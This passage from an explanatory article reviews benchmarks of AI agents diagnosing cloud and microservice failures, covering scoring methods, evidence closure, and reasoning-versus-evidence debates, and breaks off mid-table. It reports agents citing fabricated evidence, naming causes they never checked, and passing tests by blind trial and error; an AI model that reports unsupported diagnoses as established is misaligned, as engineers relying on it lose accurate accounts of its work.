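Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since May, so these scores only cover models available in the spring. Vendors have started to test their own products on SREGym. Clark and colleagues mention SREGym results for two October releases, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0.

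### Sixty faults in an hour

In the benchmarks so far, an agent deals with one incident at a time and is told that it has occurred. In *SRE-Marathon*, published in September 2026, Tian, Bai and colleagues removed both conditions. They injected about sixty faults into a live application over an hour, with around six active at any moment, and reversed each fault after four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes the agent read the alerts and had 110 seconds to act. For each fault, it could earn a third of a point for each of three steps, which it had to complete in order: grouping the alerts correctly, naming the responsible service and the faulty component or setting, and repairing the fault before it was reversed.

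Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, with 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts using fixed rules and calls a language model once per round. The second-best method, a program with no language model, scored 33.5. It looks up each alert in a table that gives a type of fault and an action. For example, if too many requests fail, it diagnoses a code bug and rolls back the latest change.

This lookup table located 36% of the faults. With Kimi K2.5, Claude Code located 5% and Codex 4%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they located 7% and 14%, respectively. The table can't be used to predict what a change will do or to answer a "what if" question, although the people who wrote it presumably could do both. Since the table locates faults without these abilities, correctly naming a fault's cause is weak evidence that an agent understands the system.

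The coding agents' low scores may partly reflect the study's design. Tian and colleagues count a diagnosis as correct only if it matches an entry in a fixed list of names, so an agent that describes the right cause in other words gets no credit. They also chose cheap models because an on-call agent has to read many alerts, and they deliberately made the hour harder than most real ones.

In these results, unlike SREGym's, agents were better at diagnosis than repair. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 located 49% of the faults but repaired under 2%. Part of the reason is that agents were too slow. When a service was configured to use a program version that couldn't be loaded, Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It reached the correct remedy, a rollback, two minutes before the fault was due to disappear,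 which was too late for the rollback to take effect. But agents also often chose the wrong remedy for the right service. One method using Kimi K2.5 located 40% of the faults but left users with about 50% more failed or slow requests than when no agent intervened.

In shorter runs with only five faults, which stayed until the end, a simple agent repaired 50% and located 20%, whereas other agents on the same benchmark diagnosed far more faults than they repaired. The short and long runs differed in several ways besides the number of faults, so the comparison can't show which difference made repair so much easier in the short runs.

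### Marks for the right words

All of these scores depend on how evaluators decide whether a diagnosis is correct. Exact matching can reject a correct diagnosis that is phrased unusually. A common alternative is to measure how similar the diagnosis is to the engineers' own account. This has a worse flaw, because a plausible wrong answer can score well.

For *CloudIR-Bench*, published in October 2026, Tran, Ha and colleagues collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that revealed the cause and asked eight language models to supply it. The models had only a summary of what had gone wrong, without tools or telemetry.

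For five and a half hours in July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to their support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the software that distributes incoming requests among machines. A model's answer was that the file upload function had failed, likely because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". The answer got high marks, even though that list covers a large part of most web applications and leaves out the load balancer.

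Tran and colleagues explain that engineers tend to write root causes in the form "A due to B", where A is what people noticed and B is what caused it. The summary already contains A, so a model can copy the part about file uploads, add any plausible B, and share many words with the correct answer. Agent A's paragraph about the connection pool would also score well this way because it describes the shortage accurately, even though it leaves out the reporting job that caused it.

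More sophisticated measures have the same problem. All eight models averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare meanings instead of counting shared words. Tran and colleagues then checked by hand 375 root causes proposed by three of the better models. Only 99 (26.4%) were correct, and just 7 of those were precise. SREGym's checklist would probably have caught the load-balancer answer, which names the wrong component and gives no concrete details of the change.

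The 26.4% is not a fair estimate of how well a current coding agent diagnoses faults, because the three models are older than those in the other benchmarks and couldn't investigate. Nothing in the summary of the upload failure pointed to a load balancer, so a careful engineer with only that text would have said she couldn't tell. The models declined to name a cause in 16 of the 375 cases, and the hand check counted those answers as wrong too.

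## When an agent names the right cause, has it traced how the fault spread?

An agent can reach a correct diagnosis by tracing a fault from the symptom back to its source, or by recognising a familiar symptom and naming the usual cause. An evaluator who grades only the submitted diagnosis, as in SREGym, gives both approaches the same mark.

*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) calls correct answers with no evidence behind them "keyword luck". To detect it, evaluators need to know the path the fault took and the evidence for each step.

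### Replaying the same incident

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, assembled this information for 754 incidents covering 57 types of fault. They ran two applications on a Kubernetes cluster, a shop with 11 microservices (OnlineBoutique) and a railway booking system with 41 (TrainTicket). They injected one fault at a time and kept the case only if the expected symptoms appeared. For each case, they ran twelve diagnostic tools on the broken system with all the arguments that made sense, and saved the responses. The tools can, for example, list Kubernetes objects, fetch logs, show which services depend on which, and open source files.

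The saved responses form a snapshot of the incident. An agent chooses a tool and a target, receives the saved response, and decides what to look at next. As in ITBench-AA, every agent works from the same record and can't repair anything. A TrainTicket snapshot holds about 1,700 responses on average, so the agent still has to work out where to look.

At the end, the agent names a faulty component and a type of fault, choosing both from lists it received at the start. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which both are right.

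Wang and colleagues score the evidence separately. For each case, annotators listed the facts, called milestones, that an investigator would need to establish to confirm the cause. Cases had about three milestones on average. A program checks whether the tool responses the agent received establish these milestones, regardless of what the agent wrote about its reasoning. If the responses establish every milestone, the investigation has evidence closure.

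### A Service that can't find its Pods

In Kubernetes, a Pod is one or more containers that run together as a unit. Kubernetes often replaces Pods, so other programs contact them through a Service, a stable network address that forwards requests to Pods. Each Pod has labels, which are short tags such as app=currencyservice, and each Service has a selector, which lists the labels a Pod must have to receive its requests. If no Pod has all of those labels, the Service can't forward the requests, even if every Pod is running properly.

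One of the OnlineBoutique cases has this fault. The selector for the currency service requires the labels app=currencyservice and env=production, but the Pods don't have env=production. The annotators defined four milestones:

- M1: The Service has no endpoints, which means that it has no Pods to forward requests to.
- M2: The selector requires both labels.
- M3: The Pods lack env=production.
- M4: The application's configuration file shows both the selector and the labels that its Pods get.

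Reading the configuration file (M4) is an alternative to looking up the selector and the Pods' labels separately, so the required evidence is:

M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))

Suppose an agent sees that the Service has no endpoints, reads the selector, and reports that the selector doesn't match the Pods' labels. The answer is correct, but the agent has established only M1 and M2, because it never read the Pods' labels.

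The coverage score measures how much of the required evidence the agent found. Where the formula has "and", the score is the average of the parts, and where it has "or", the score is that of the better alternative. M2 and M3 together score (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and M4 scores 0, so the part in brackets scores 0.5. Averaging this with M1 gives:

coverage = (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75

Closure is all or nothing, so the agent scores 0 on it.

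An agent did almost the same thing in another case. The shipping service had no endpoints, and its selector required app=shipping_service. The agent reported a mismatch without looking up the Pods' labels, which were app=shippingservice, with no underscore. An experienced engineer might have suspected the underscore too, but a Service also has no endpoints if someone has set the number of Pods behind it to zero, which is another of the 57 faults.

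In a TrainTicket case, the login service couldn't reach its database on port 34001. The agent correctly concluded that the port number was wrong but never looked up the right one, 3306. The connection could have failed the same way if the database had been down.

In a third case, the time within which 90% of requests to the product catalogue finished rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which did contain a three-second pause. The list of permitted answers may have helped, because it includes only eight code defects and "artificial delay" is one of them. Few engineers would think of that cause unprompted.

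### Right answers without the evidence

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models. Joint accuracy averaged 59% on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1, an openly available model, scored highest on OnlineBoutique at 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on TrainTicket at 68%.

GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of cases correctly on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket, but many of its correct answers lacked some of the required evidence. These made up 33.1% of all OnlineBoutique cases, or almost half of its correct answers there, and 29.4% of all TrainTicket cases, or more than 40% of its correct answers there. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, more often had complete evidence but gave a wrong answer. The first and last columns of the table follow from the overall accuracy.

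| Model and application | Right, complete evidence | Right, incomplete evidence | Wrong, complete evidence | Wrong, incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OnlineBoutique | 35% | 33% | 4% | 28% |
| GPT-5, TrainTicket | 39% | 29% | 2% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, OnlineBoutique | 33% | 9% | 22% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B, TrainTicket | 21% | 4% | 18% | 57% |

On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 was right in about 90% of investigations where it had complete evidence and in 54% of the others. On TrainTicket, the figures were 96% and 49%. Engineers therefore have good reason to ask what an agent looked at, although some of the difference may come from easy faults, as with SREGym's repairs.

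Qwen3-14B was wrong in about 40% of the OnlineBoutique cases in which it had complete evidence. It made far more tool calls than GPT-5, and about a quarter of them were repeats. An agent that makes many requests will come across much of the evidence whether or not it recognises what it has found. So closure doesn't establish understanding either, because an agent can retrieve a selector and a Pod's labels without comparing them.

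Wang and colleagues also grouped the faults by how directly the symptoms reveal them. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Five other models also diagnosed none of the hard faults, and the best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, diagnosed 29%. The hard faults are overloaded processors, network delays and lost network packets. The Pods look healthy, no log message identifies the fault, and the slowness spreads to many services, so the agent must find which slow service is delaying the others.

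Medium faults often require evidence from several components, but GPT-5 had complete evidence in only 24% of those cases, so its success with them doesn't show that it can trace a fault. It seems to have been very good at recognising what a clue usually means, which doesn't help when the system provides no clear clue. Tracing is also harder when the only evidence is a set of changed timings, so the zero doesn't prove that GPT-5 can't do it.

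The harness makes a large difference. In the main comparison, all eleven models ran in a simple loop with at most 20 steps. Wang and colleagues later ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop and in Codex, allowing up to 50 diagnostic tool calls in each. On TrainTicket, Codex raised closure from 38% to 81% and joint accuracy from 55% to 67%. The model could therefore find much of the missing evidence if the harness kept it investigating. An engineer who uses a full coding agent may see fewer gaps than the main comparison suggests.

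### Would an expert have stopped there too?

Experienced engineers also stop investigating when a log line strongly suggests the cause. If a log shows that the database rejected a user's password, few would check the stored password before saying that the credentials are wrong. The annotators may have missed other valid ways of reaching the same conclusion.

Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude one such way, which is to rule out the alternatives. They require an agent to see the faulty setting or resource itself to achieve closure, because they think anyone about to change something should look at it first. That's sensible before a repair, but it's stricter than necessary for an engineer who only wants to know whether a diagnosis is probably right.

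Wang and colleagues checked whether the gaps were real by reading a random sample of 100 investigations by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B in which the answer was right but the evidence incomplete. In 73% of them, the agent had stopped at an error message or event that pointed to the fault, without checking the setting or resource behind it. In another 22%, the evidence fitted more than one fault and the agent guessed. In the remaining 5%, the agent had established the cause by a valid path that the annotators hadn't listed. Giving credit for these would change the overall closure scores by less than 0.02, so overlooked paths can't explain the gap if the researchers judged their own annotations fairly.

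The comparison with experts is harder to dismiss, because an expert might also have stopped in those 73% of cases. Whether it was reasonable to stop depends on how often the same message appears with a different fault. The audit can't show this because it covers only correct answers, and one would also have to count the investigations in which an agent stopped at a similar message and was wrong. In TrainTicket, for example, several services share a database, and agents sometimes blamed the service that logged a database error when the fault was in the database. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how common this was, and they report no results for human engineers on the same cases.

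Some faults leave no log line that reveals the cause. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) studies errors in data pipelines, where each table feeds the next. In its example, a company's daily revenue appears as $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates, and no program reports an error. One agent inspects the exchange rates and the payments, while another reads only the revenue figure and a build log. Both correctly blame the exchange-rate table, but the second agent has guessed.

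Kwok and colleagues tested seven models. On average, a model named the right cause in 48% of cases, and 18% of its correct answers were unsupported. An answer counts as unsupported only if the agent inspected less than half of the accepted path, which is a more lenient standard than closure. But Kwok and colleagues accept only one path per case, so they may have marked some sound investigations as unsupported.

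An expert who stops early can usually describe the rest of the path without looking at it. An agent might also have worked out the steps it didn't check, but a closure score wouldn't reflect this because it depends only on what the agent saw.

### Components and the links between them

Lu and colleagues tested for this kind of knowledge, at least in part. At the end of each run, the agent had to write down the whole path from the fault to the symptom, including any steps it had only inferred. They compared its answer with annotated paths for 500 TrainTicket incidents and scored the components and the links between them separately. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if the agent leaves things out or adds things that don't belong. For links, the formula is:

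link score = 2 × correct links ÷ (links the agent reported + links in the annotated path)

In the online-shop example, the path from the reporting job through the database and the payment service to the page has four components and three links. Suppose an agent names all four components and gets the last two links right, but thinks the reporting job slowed the payment service directly. Its component score is 1, and its link score is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.67.

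This is the highest average link score that any agent reached, even in runs where it found the true source. The table shows four of the ten combinations of agent and model. mABC is a group of cooperating agents built for diagnosis, and ThinkDepth.ai is a general research agent.

| Agent and model | Found the source | Component score when right | Link score when right | Link score when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
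| mABC, Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

mABC's correct answers were close to what "keyword luck" would produce, since it found the source in over 40% of cases but described almost none of the path. The better agents had a real but incomplete picture of how the fault spread.

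When Lu and colleagues switched ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet, a stronger model, it found the source of the fault almost 11 percentage points more often, but its link score in correct runs hardly changed. Comparing only correct runs may understate the improvement, because Sonnet's correct runs probably include difficult cases that Qwen got wrong. Across all runs, the link score rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

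The annotated paths are less certain than the injected faults. One annotator drafted each path, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected it. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the paths, but this only shows that the drafts looked acceptable. Two engineers working from scratch might have drawn different links. TrainTicket is also public software, so a model may have learned in training which services call each other and may report links it never checked. ThinkDepth.ai asserted a link between two services without testing it in the traces in 54% of its failed runs with Sonnet and 68% of those with Qwen.

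Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, argue that datasets which record only the root cause reduce diagnosis to "naive pattern matching". They use what they know about the injected fault to reconstruct its path step by step. According to Lu and colleagues, agents on this benchmark identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. If both figures are shares of the same attempts, at least 19% of the correct answers came without a verified path. Several researchers worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams.

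### Patches that pass after trial and error

Agents can also fix bugs without a sound investigation. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which an agent's fix for a bug in a public software project passed the tests. It classified 10.7% of these runs as "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. In some of them, the agent didn't verify its work. In others, it retried edits blindly, repeatedly broke what it had already fixed, or read, edited and tested the code in a confused order. The rates therefore include more than unverified patches.

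To score a run, Sahoo and colleagues combine other successful runs on the same bug into a map of known solutions. A run earns points for resembling a known solution and for moving sensibly from reading code to editing and then testing it. They set the cutoff for luck at 47 points out of 100, about the score that best separated passes from failures in an earlier set of runs. A Lucky Pass is roughly a successful run whose steps look like those of a failed one. An unusual but well-reasoned solution could fall into this group, and an agent could follow the normal order of work without understanding why its patch fixes the bug.

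Sahoo and colleagues warn that agents that depend on trial and error may behave unpredictably where tests are expensive or actions are irreversible, as they often are in live infrastructure.

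## Do wrong diagnoses come from bad reasoning or from missing evidence?

When an agent blames the wrong component, the engineer who relies on it needs to know whether it reasoned badly or lacked evidence. If the model reasons badly about systems, better telemetry won't help much, and she should get a stronger model or check its conclusions more strictly. If it reasons well but never saw the decisive fact, she should change what she gives it to read. SREGym had examples of both. When the database password was wrong, agents had seen the evidence and still blamed a shortage of memory. When a disk was failing, no agent proposed checking it.

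Researchers disagree about whether bad reasoning or missing evidence matters more. One way to find out is to give the agent the evidence it would otherwise have to search for and see whether its diagnosis is still wrong.

### Reasoning without the search

Riddell and colleagues designed their simplified task to separate bad reasoning from missing evidence. They took recorded telemetry from two applications with injected faults and used ordinary programs to pick out alerts. The alerts were error messages, rare log messages, abnormal calls between services, and measurements more than three standard deviations from their average. They also mapped by hand which services in each application call each other and which machine each service runs on.

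The model received the alerts for one fault and had to rank the three most likely causes. For each, it named a component, a type of fault and a path through the map. It couldn't write code or search the raw telemetry. Its tools only looked up alerts and connections, and they always returned the same response to the same request.

In normal use, an agent can fail because it wrote a faulty query, had too many log messages to read, or never opened the right file. This design removes most of those causes, so a wrong answer is better evidence of how the model reasons.

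Riddell and colleagues simulated 48,000 failures with six openly available models and three workflows. In the first workflow, the model received the alerts and the whole map at once and answered in a single pass. In the second, it alternated between thinking and tool calls, as coding agents do. In the third, it wrote a plan and then carried it out.

The best model, Qwen 3 32B, did far better than chance but was still usually wrong. The table shows how often it named both the right component and the right fault type, using its best workflow for each application.

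| Application | First guess right | One of three guesses right | Three random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 components, 5 types of fault | 31% | 36% | 6% |
| 60 components, 15 types of fault | 3.5% | 8.8% | 0.4% |

Exploring the map step by step often didn't improve the diagnosis, and it made the smallest model, Llama 3.2, much less accurate. In the smaller application, Llama 3.2 had the right component among its three guesses in 31% of cases when it answered in one pass, but in only 5% when it had to plan first.

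Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, most models found the right component less often, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, they were worse at naming the type of fault. But without traces, they usually got better at naming the component and fault together, by up to about 7 points, which suggests that missing evidence isn't the whole problem. The trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and they drew the models' attention to which services call each other and away from other connections, such as a shared machine. The reporting job and the payment service in the online-shop example had that kind of connection.

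But the design doesn't guarantee that the remaining evidence was sufficient. The alerts came from automatic filters, which kept only the first of many similar log messages and may have dropped a decisive one. Riddell and colleagues report no results for engineers working from the same alerts, so nobody knows what score was achievable. They also chose models that a company could run on its own machines, which are much weaker than the models in current coding agents.

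### Common mistakes and costly ones

To find out how the models went wrong, Riddell and colleagues had GPT-5 look for the 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the records. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its results and reported close agreement. An average record contained about five kinds of failure. The most common group concerns individual claims:

- **Fabricated evidence:** The model cites a rise in a database's disk activity, but no such alert exists.
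- **Insufficient evidence:** The alert exists but is too weak or unspecific to support the claim. Agent A's log message would be an example if the agent had cited it as proof that the connection pool was too small.
- **Wrong order of events:** The model blames a background save at 12:20 for memory problems that began at 12:15. Claude made this mistake during the faulty release, when it blamed the change for an alert that had fired earlier.
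- **Unsupported cause:** The model claims that heavy disk writes on a machine slowed a shipping service running there, but the map shows no such service on that machine.

Apart from the comparisons with agent A and Claude, these examples come from the instructions that Riddell and colleagues wrote for GPT-5.

Four other failures best predicted a wrong answer: settling on one explanation early, repeating the same planning without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim after a tool had contradicted it. For instance, a model's final answer might still attribute the problem to a cache discarding data after a tool had shown that the cache was normal. A correct answer was at least 45% less likely when one of these failures was present.

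This is a correlation, and a hard incident could cause both the repetition and the wrong answer. But it is consistent with SREGym, where agents held on to the first plausible anomaly they found. It also suggests that engineers should worry more about an investigation that never considered an alternative than about one weak claim. Insufficient evidence appeared slightly more often with correct answers than with wrong ones. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to name three causes, because a model that has found the right one still has to add two others.

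### Is the model at fault, or the agent built around it?

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, attribute wrong diagnoses to the agent's design. They ran the agent that comes with the OpenRCA benchmark on all 335 of its incidents with five models, for 1,675 runs. This agent has to search the raw telemetry. Its Controller decides what to investigate and writes instructions in plain English, and its Executor turns them into Python code, runs it and sends back a summary. Depending on the model, between 3.9% and 12.5% of the diagnoses were completely correct.

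Kim and colleagues used Claude Code to look for 12 kinds of failure in the records, and people verified its classifications. Seven kinds arise within one part's reasoning or code, three in communication between the two parts, and two when the agent runs out of memory or steps. The five most common kinds are all among the first seven.

| Failure | Share of runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
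| Gave data a meaning it didn't have | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Skipped relevant components or measurements | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Wrote code that didn't run correctly | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Relied on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |

The top row gives the share of runs in which the agent reasoned badly about evidence it had, and the second row gives the share in which evidence was missing. The two shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the runs had both problems.

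All five models ran in the same agent and had high rates of these two failures. Kim and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the agent's architecture rather than the individual models. That doesn't follow, because the models could share a weakness. Showing that the architecture is responsible would require changing it while keeping the model the same.

They did this for communication by letting the Controller see the Executor's code and full output, and by giving the Executor more of the Controller's analysis. Communication failures fell by up to 15 percentage points, and all four models they tested got more diagnoses completely right. But the numbers are tiny. GPT-5 mini, for example, went from 0 to 2 completely correct diagnoses out of 41 incidents. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no communication failures even with the original design, so the failure rate also depends on the model.

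Changing the prompt didn't help with the most common failure, misreading data. When Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to state a hypothesis for every category of measurement, it looked at more data but misread it about as often as before. In another test, they described the common failures in the prompt, and the agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues call this misreading "a structural property of the generation process", which sounds more like a weakness of language models than of one agent's architecture.

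### Was the evidence there?

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to sort the errors by cause directly. They also used OpenRCA, but GPT-5.2 worked from unusual readings that a program had picked out in advance. For 70 incidents in an online shop, they gave a separate auditing agent the true answer and asked it to build a chain of evidence leading to it. They counted a reasoning gap when the evidence was available but the original agent had reached a wrong conclusion, and ambiguous data when the auditor found no such evidence. They judged the component, the type of fault and the start time separately.

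| Part of the diagnosis | Correct | Reasoning gap | Ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

Of the 130 errors, 120 (92%) were reasoning gaps. At face value, this strongly supports the view that models reason badly about systems.

However, the method overstates how often bad reasoning is to blame, because the auditor knew the answer. In the online-shop example, an auditor who had been told about the reporting job could easily have built a convincing argument from agent A's log message to that job, even though the message fitted other causes equally well. Gopal and Krishnan recognise this and describe their count of ambiguous data as a minimum.

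Two engineers from their company judged a sample of 30 errors and agreed with the auditor about as well as they agreed with each other. But the engineers, like the auditor, had seen the answers. A better check would be to give engineers the evidence without the answer and count how many find the cause.

The definition of a reasoning gap includes cases where the decisive numbers were in files the agent could have used but didn't bring up. Someone who blames missing evidence would count those cases as support for their view.

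Some of the difficulty comes from the recordings. In 26 of the 70 incidents, a second injected fault fell within the same half hour, so a sensible investigation could have found traces of that fault instead. Kim and colleagues used these incidents too, and the larger application in Riddell and colleagues' study comes from the same part of OpenRCA. Overlapping faults may therefore have lowered the scores in all three studies.

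### The same evidence with different instructions

In one of the 70 incidents, the shipping service was reading far too much from disk. The agent noticed "very large fs reads" (file system reads) there but didn't say how large they were. The shipping service had read about 2,410 megabytes, roughly 155 times the 15.5 megabytes the agent reported for the checkout service. The agent blamed the checkout service and dismissed the shipping service because the shipping service's trouble had started later.

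Gopal and Krishnan reran the incident after giving the agent written rules for telling faults apart in this application. One rule was that sustained reads of over 100 megabytes per measurement indicate a disk-reading fault. The agent then listed the figures for both services and chose the right service. It had the same readings available as before, but now also had guidance on which ones to compare.

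That example isn't a fair test on its own, because the rules came from incidents in the same deployment of the shop. For a fairer test, Gopal and Krishnan used a program to extract rules from the 70 audited incidents, then applied them to 78 incidents in a second deployment. They also tested the agent with and without a fixed five-step procedure they wrote for it.

| Instructions | Incidents solved, out of 78 |
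|---|---|
| Five steps, no rules | 11 |
| Five steps, rules the model wrote without seeing any incidents | 15 |
| Five steps, manually written rules | 19 |
| Five steps, rules extracted from past incidents | 28 |
| No fixed steps, no rules | 22 |
| No fixed steps, rules extracted from past incidents | 33 |

The rise from 11 to 28 remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The other differences in the table are less certain.

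For the second row, the model had only the names of the faults and measurements, so its rules reflect its general knowledge of such systems, and they helped only a little. The agent seems not to have known how particular faults look in this application, as one would expect if it had a partial system model. The extracted rules don't necessarily give it a better system model, though, because a rule that links a reading to a fault can work like the lookup table in SRE-Marathon.

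The five steps appear to have made the agent worse. In one of them, the agent had to rank possible causes by when their symptoms began and favour the earliest. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted only that rule, the agent solved 19 incidents instead of 11. They suspect the rule hurt because the first readings in a recording are often left over from the previous fault. This result comes from a single run, but it shows how hard it is to assign blame, because the bad reasoning visible in the trajectory came from the agent's instructions.

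### An incident with the answer in the prompt

*The hard part of AI root cause analysis* (Sivko, 2026) argues that missing evidence is now the main problem. Sivko writes for Coroot, which sells monitoring software with AI diagnosis, and he relies on the company's test of a single incident. Coroot's software first compared the telemetry and wrote up its findings. Sivko then gave this text of about 9,800 tokens (word fragments) to each of eleven models, which had no tools.

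The incident was a slow connection between a shop's catalogue service and its Postgres database. A fault-injection program was delaying the network traffic on purpose, and the text included a Kubernetes event showing that the program had started when the slowdown began. The right fix was to delete both the experiment and the schedule that would restart it.

The text could also mislead a model. Postgres includes the time spent sending the result in a query's duration, so a slow network makes the database look slow. The model had to recognise that the delay was outside the database.

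Five models passed, including all three leading commercial ones. Four found the cause but gave an incomplete fix or ignored the formatting instructions. Two failed. One found the experiment but tried to delete the wrong thing. The other, Qwen3 Coder Next, wrongly blamed the database, which was the trap, and recommended giving it more capacity. Qwen3 Coder Next had all the necessary facts, so this was bad reasoning even by Sivko's account.

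Sivko concludes that the reasoning part of diagnosis is "basically solved" and that the hard part is preparing the right information. In his test, several current models separated a cause from a misleading symptom in a short, well-organised text. Each model answered only once, about one incident, so the test can't measure how often they do this. Sivko also set the pass mark and judged the answers himself, and his company sells the kind of preparation he recommends.

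The incident was easier than most in one respect, because it left an event that identified the fault and its starting time, which real failures seldom do. The fault-injection tool was the right answer here, whereas ITBench-AA deducts points from an agent that names it as a cause. Sivko's best models are also far stronger than those in Riddell and colleagues' study, so the difference in results may be due as much to the models as to the preparation.

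Gopal and Krishnan's results give some reason to doubt that preparing the evidence is enough. They also ran OpenRCA's own agent, which searches the raw telemetry, with GPT-5.2, and it solved 21 of the 148 incidents across both deployments. Their agent with prepared evidence and no rules solved 23. The two agents differed in other ways, but the results show no sign of a large gain from preparation alone.

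### Knowing what to look for

An older test by another vendor did the opposite of Sivko's and left all the searching to the model. Palacin and Brown (2025), in *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, describe an experiment at ClickHouse, a database company that also sells tools for searching telemetry. (SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep online services running.) They gave models access to the telemetry from a demonstration shop and told them only that users had reported issues.

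In one case, payments were failing for customers with gold loyalty status. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 found this without help. Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed a connection that stayed open for minutes and proposed three changes. The connection was supposed to stay open because it delivered live updates to the shop's settings, and Gemini even mentioned the live updates in its explanation. When Palacin and Brown told Gemini that the problems occurred during payment, it found the real cause.

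In another case, a faulty cache was overloading the recommendation service. Claude Sonnet 4 traced the problem to that service and found 12 restarts that the engineers had missed in their own investigation, but it identified the cache as the cause only after someone asked why the service was using all its processor time.

Palacin and Brown concluded in August 2025 that models couldn't yet diagnose failures on their own. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, whose failures are now mainly of historical interest. The effect of the hints is still instructive because the hints gave the models no new telemetry. Gemini could have examined the payment service from the start, and Claude could have investigated why the processor was so busy.

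An investigator needs some idea of how the system could have failed before choosing what to examine. Agent B looked at the database's disks because it had noticed payments holding their connections longer and knew that payments depend on the database. An engineer who hands agent A the disk readings and the list of running jobs has already done the part of the diagnosis that involves choosing what to examine. Agent A may then answer correctly, but it had lacked that evidence only because it hadn't thought to look for it.

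An agent that misreads evidence can also fail to collect more of it. If it mistakes a slow network for a slow database, it will probably query the database next and never examine the network. The run would then show both bad reasoning and missing evidence, as at least 35% of the runs in Kim and colleagues' study did.

One objection is that this sets a higher standard for agents than for people. Engineers also rely on dashboards and alerts that colleagues designed, and a doctor may understand an X-ray that someone else ordered. An agent may also fail to look for evidence only because its harness lets it stop too early, as GLM-5.1's better evidence closure in Codex suggests.

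Prepared evidence may well be enough for familiar failures, but a program that prepares it can select only what its designers expected to matter. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's incidents, the cart service was repeatedly resending lost network packets. Their filter flagged packet resending on a machine that didn't host the service and missed it on the machines that did. The agent received 253 unusual readings from the cart service, none of which indicated resent packets, and concluded that the cause was a disk problem on the machine the filter had flagged.

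## Why can a language model explain what it cannot apply?

The agents in these studies rarely had trouble writing a diagnosis, even when they had looked in the wrong place or misread what they found. The way developers train language models helps explain this.

### What the training text contains

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word fragment in a passage. The training software adjusts the network to make the actual next fragment more probable. The training text includes manuals, forum threads, bug reports and published accounts of outages. Many of those accounts describe a symptom, then its cause, then the fix. A model that has learned this pattern can continue from a symptom to a cause and a fix in the right vocabulary.

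The cause it names will often be a sensible guess. Suppose that 100 published incidents involved the log message that agent A read. In 50 the connection pool was too small, in 30 a bug kept connections from being returned, and in 20 the database was slow. (These numbers are invented.) A model that always blamed the small pool would be right half the time without looking at anything else, and its explanation would be just as well written the other half of the time. The model has learned something like this:

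P(cause | symptom), averaged over the systems people have written about

The engineer needs something else:

P(cause | symptom, current state of this system)

The second probability depends on facts that no training text contains, such as how busy the database's disks are today. An agent can get these facts by running commands, but the model then has to base its answer on them, even when they contradict the usual answer.

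Published accounts are also a biased sample, because engineers tend to write them after finding the cause. In the training text, the words "root cause" are probably followed by a cause far more often than by an admission that nobody knows. This may be one reason the models in Tran and colleagues' study almost always named a cause, even though they had no telemetry.

### Familiar words with local meanings

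If this account is right, a model should make most of its mistakes where a system differs from most other systems. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested a similar prediction about words. In one of their contracts, "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list, and a clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. They asked whether the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it saw only the clause, and right when it also saw the definition.

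A more controlled test used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, with the definitions withheld. The table shows how often two models gave wrong answers.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
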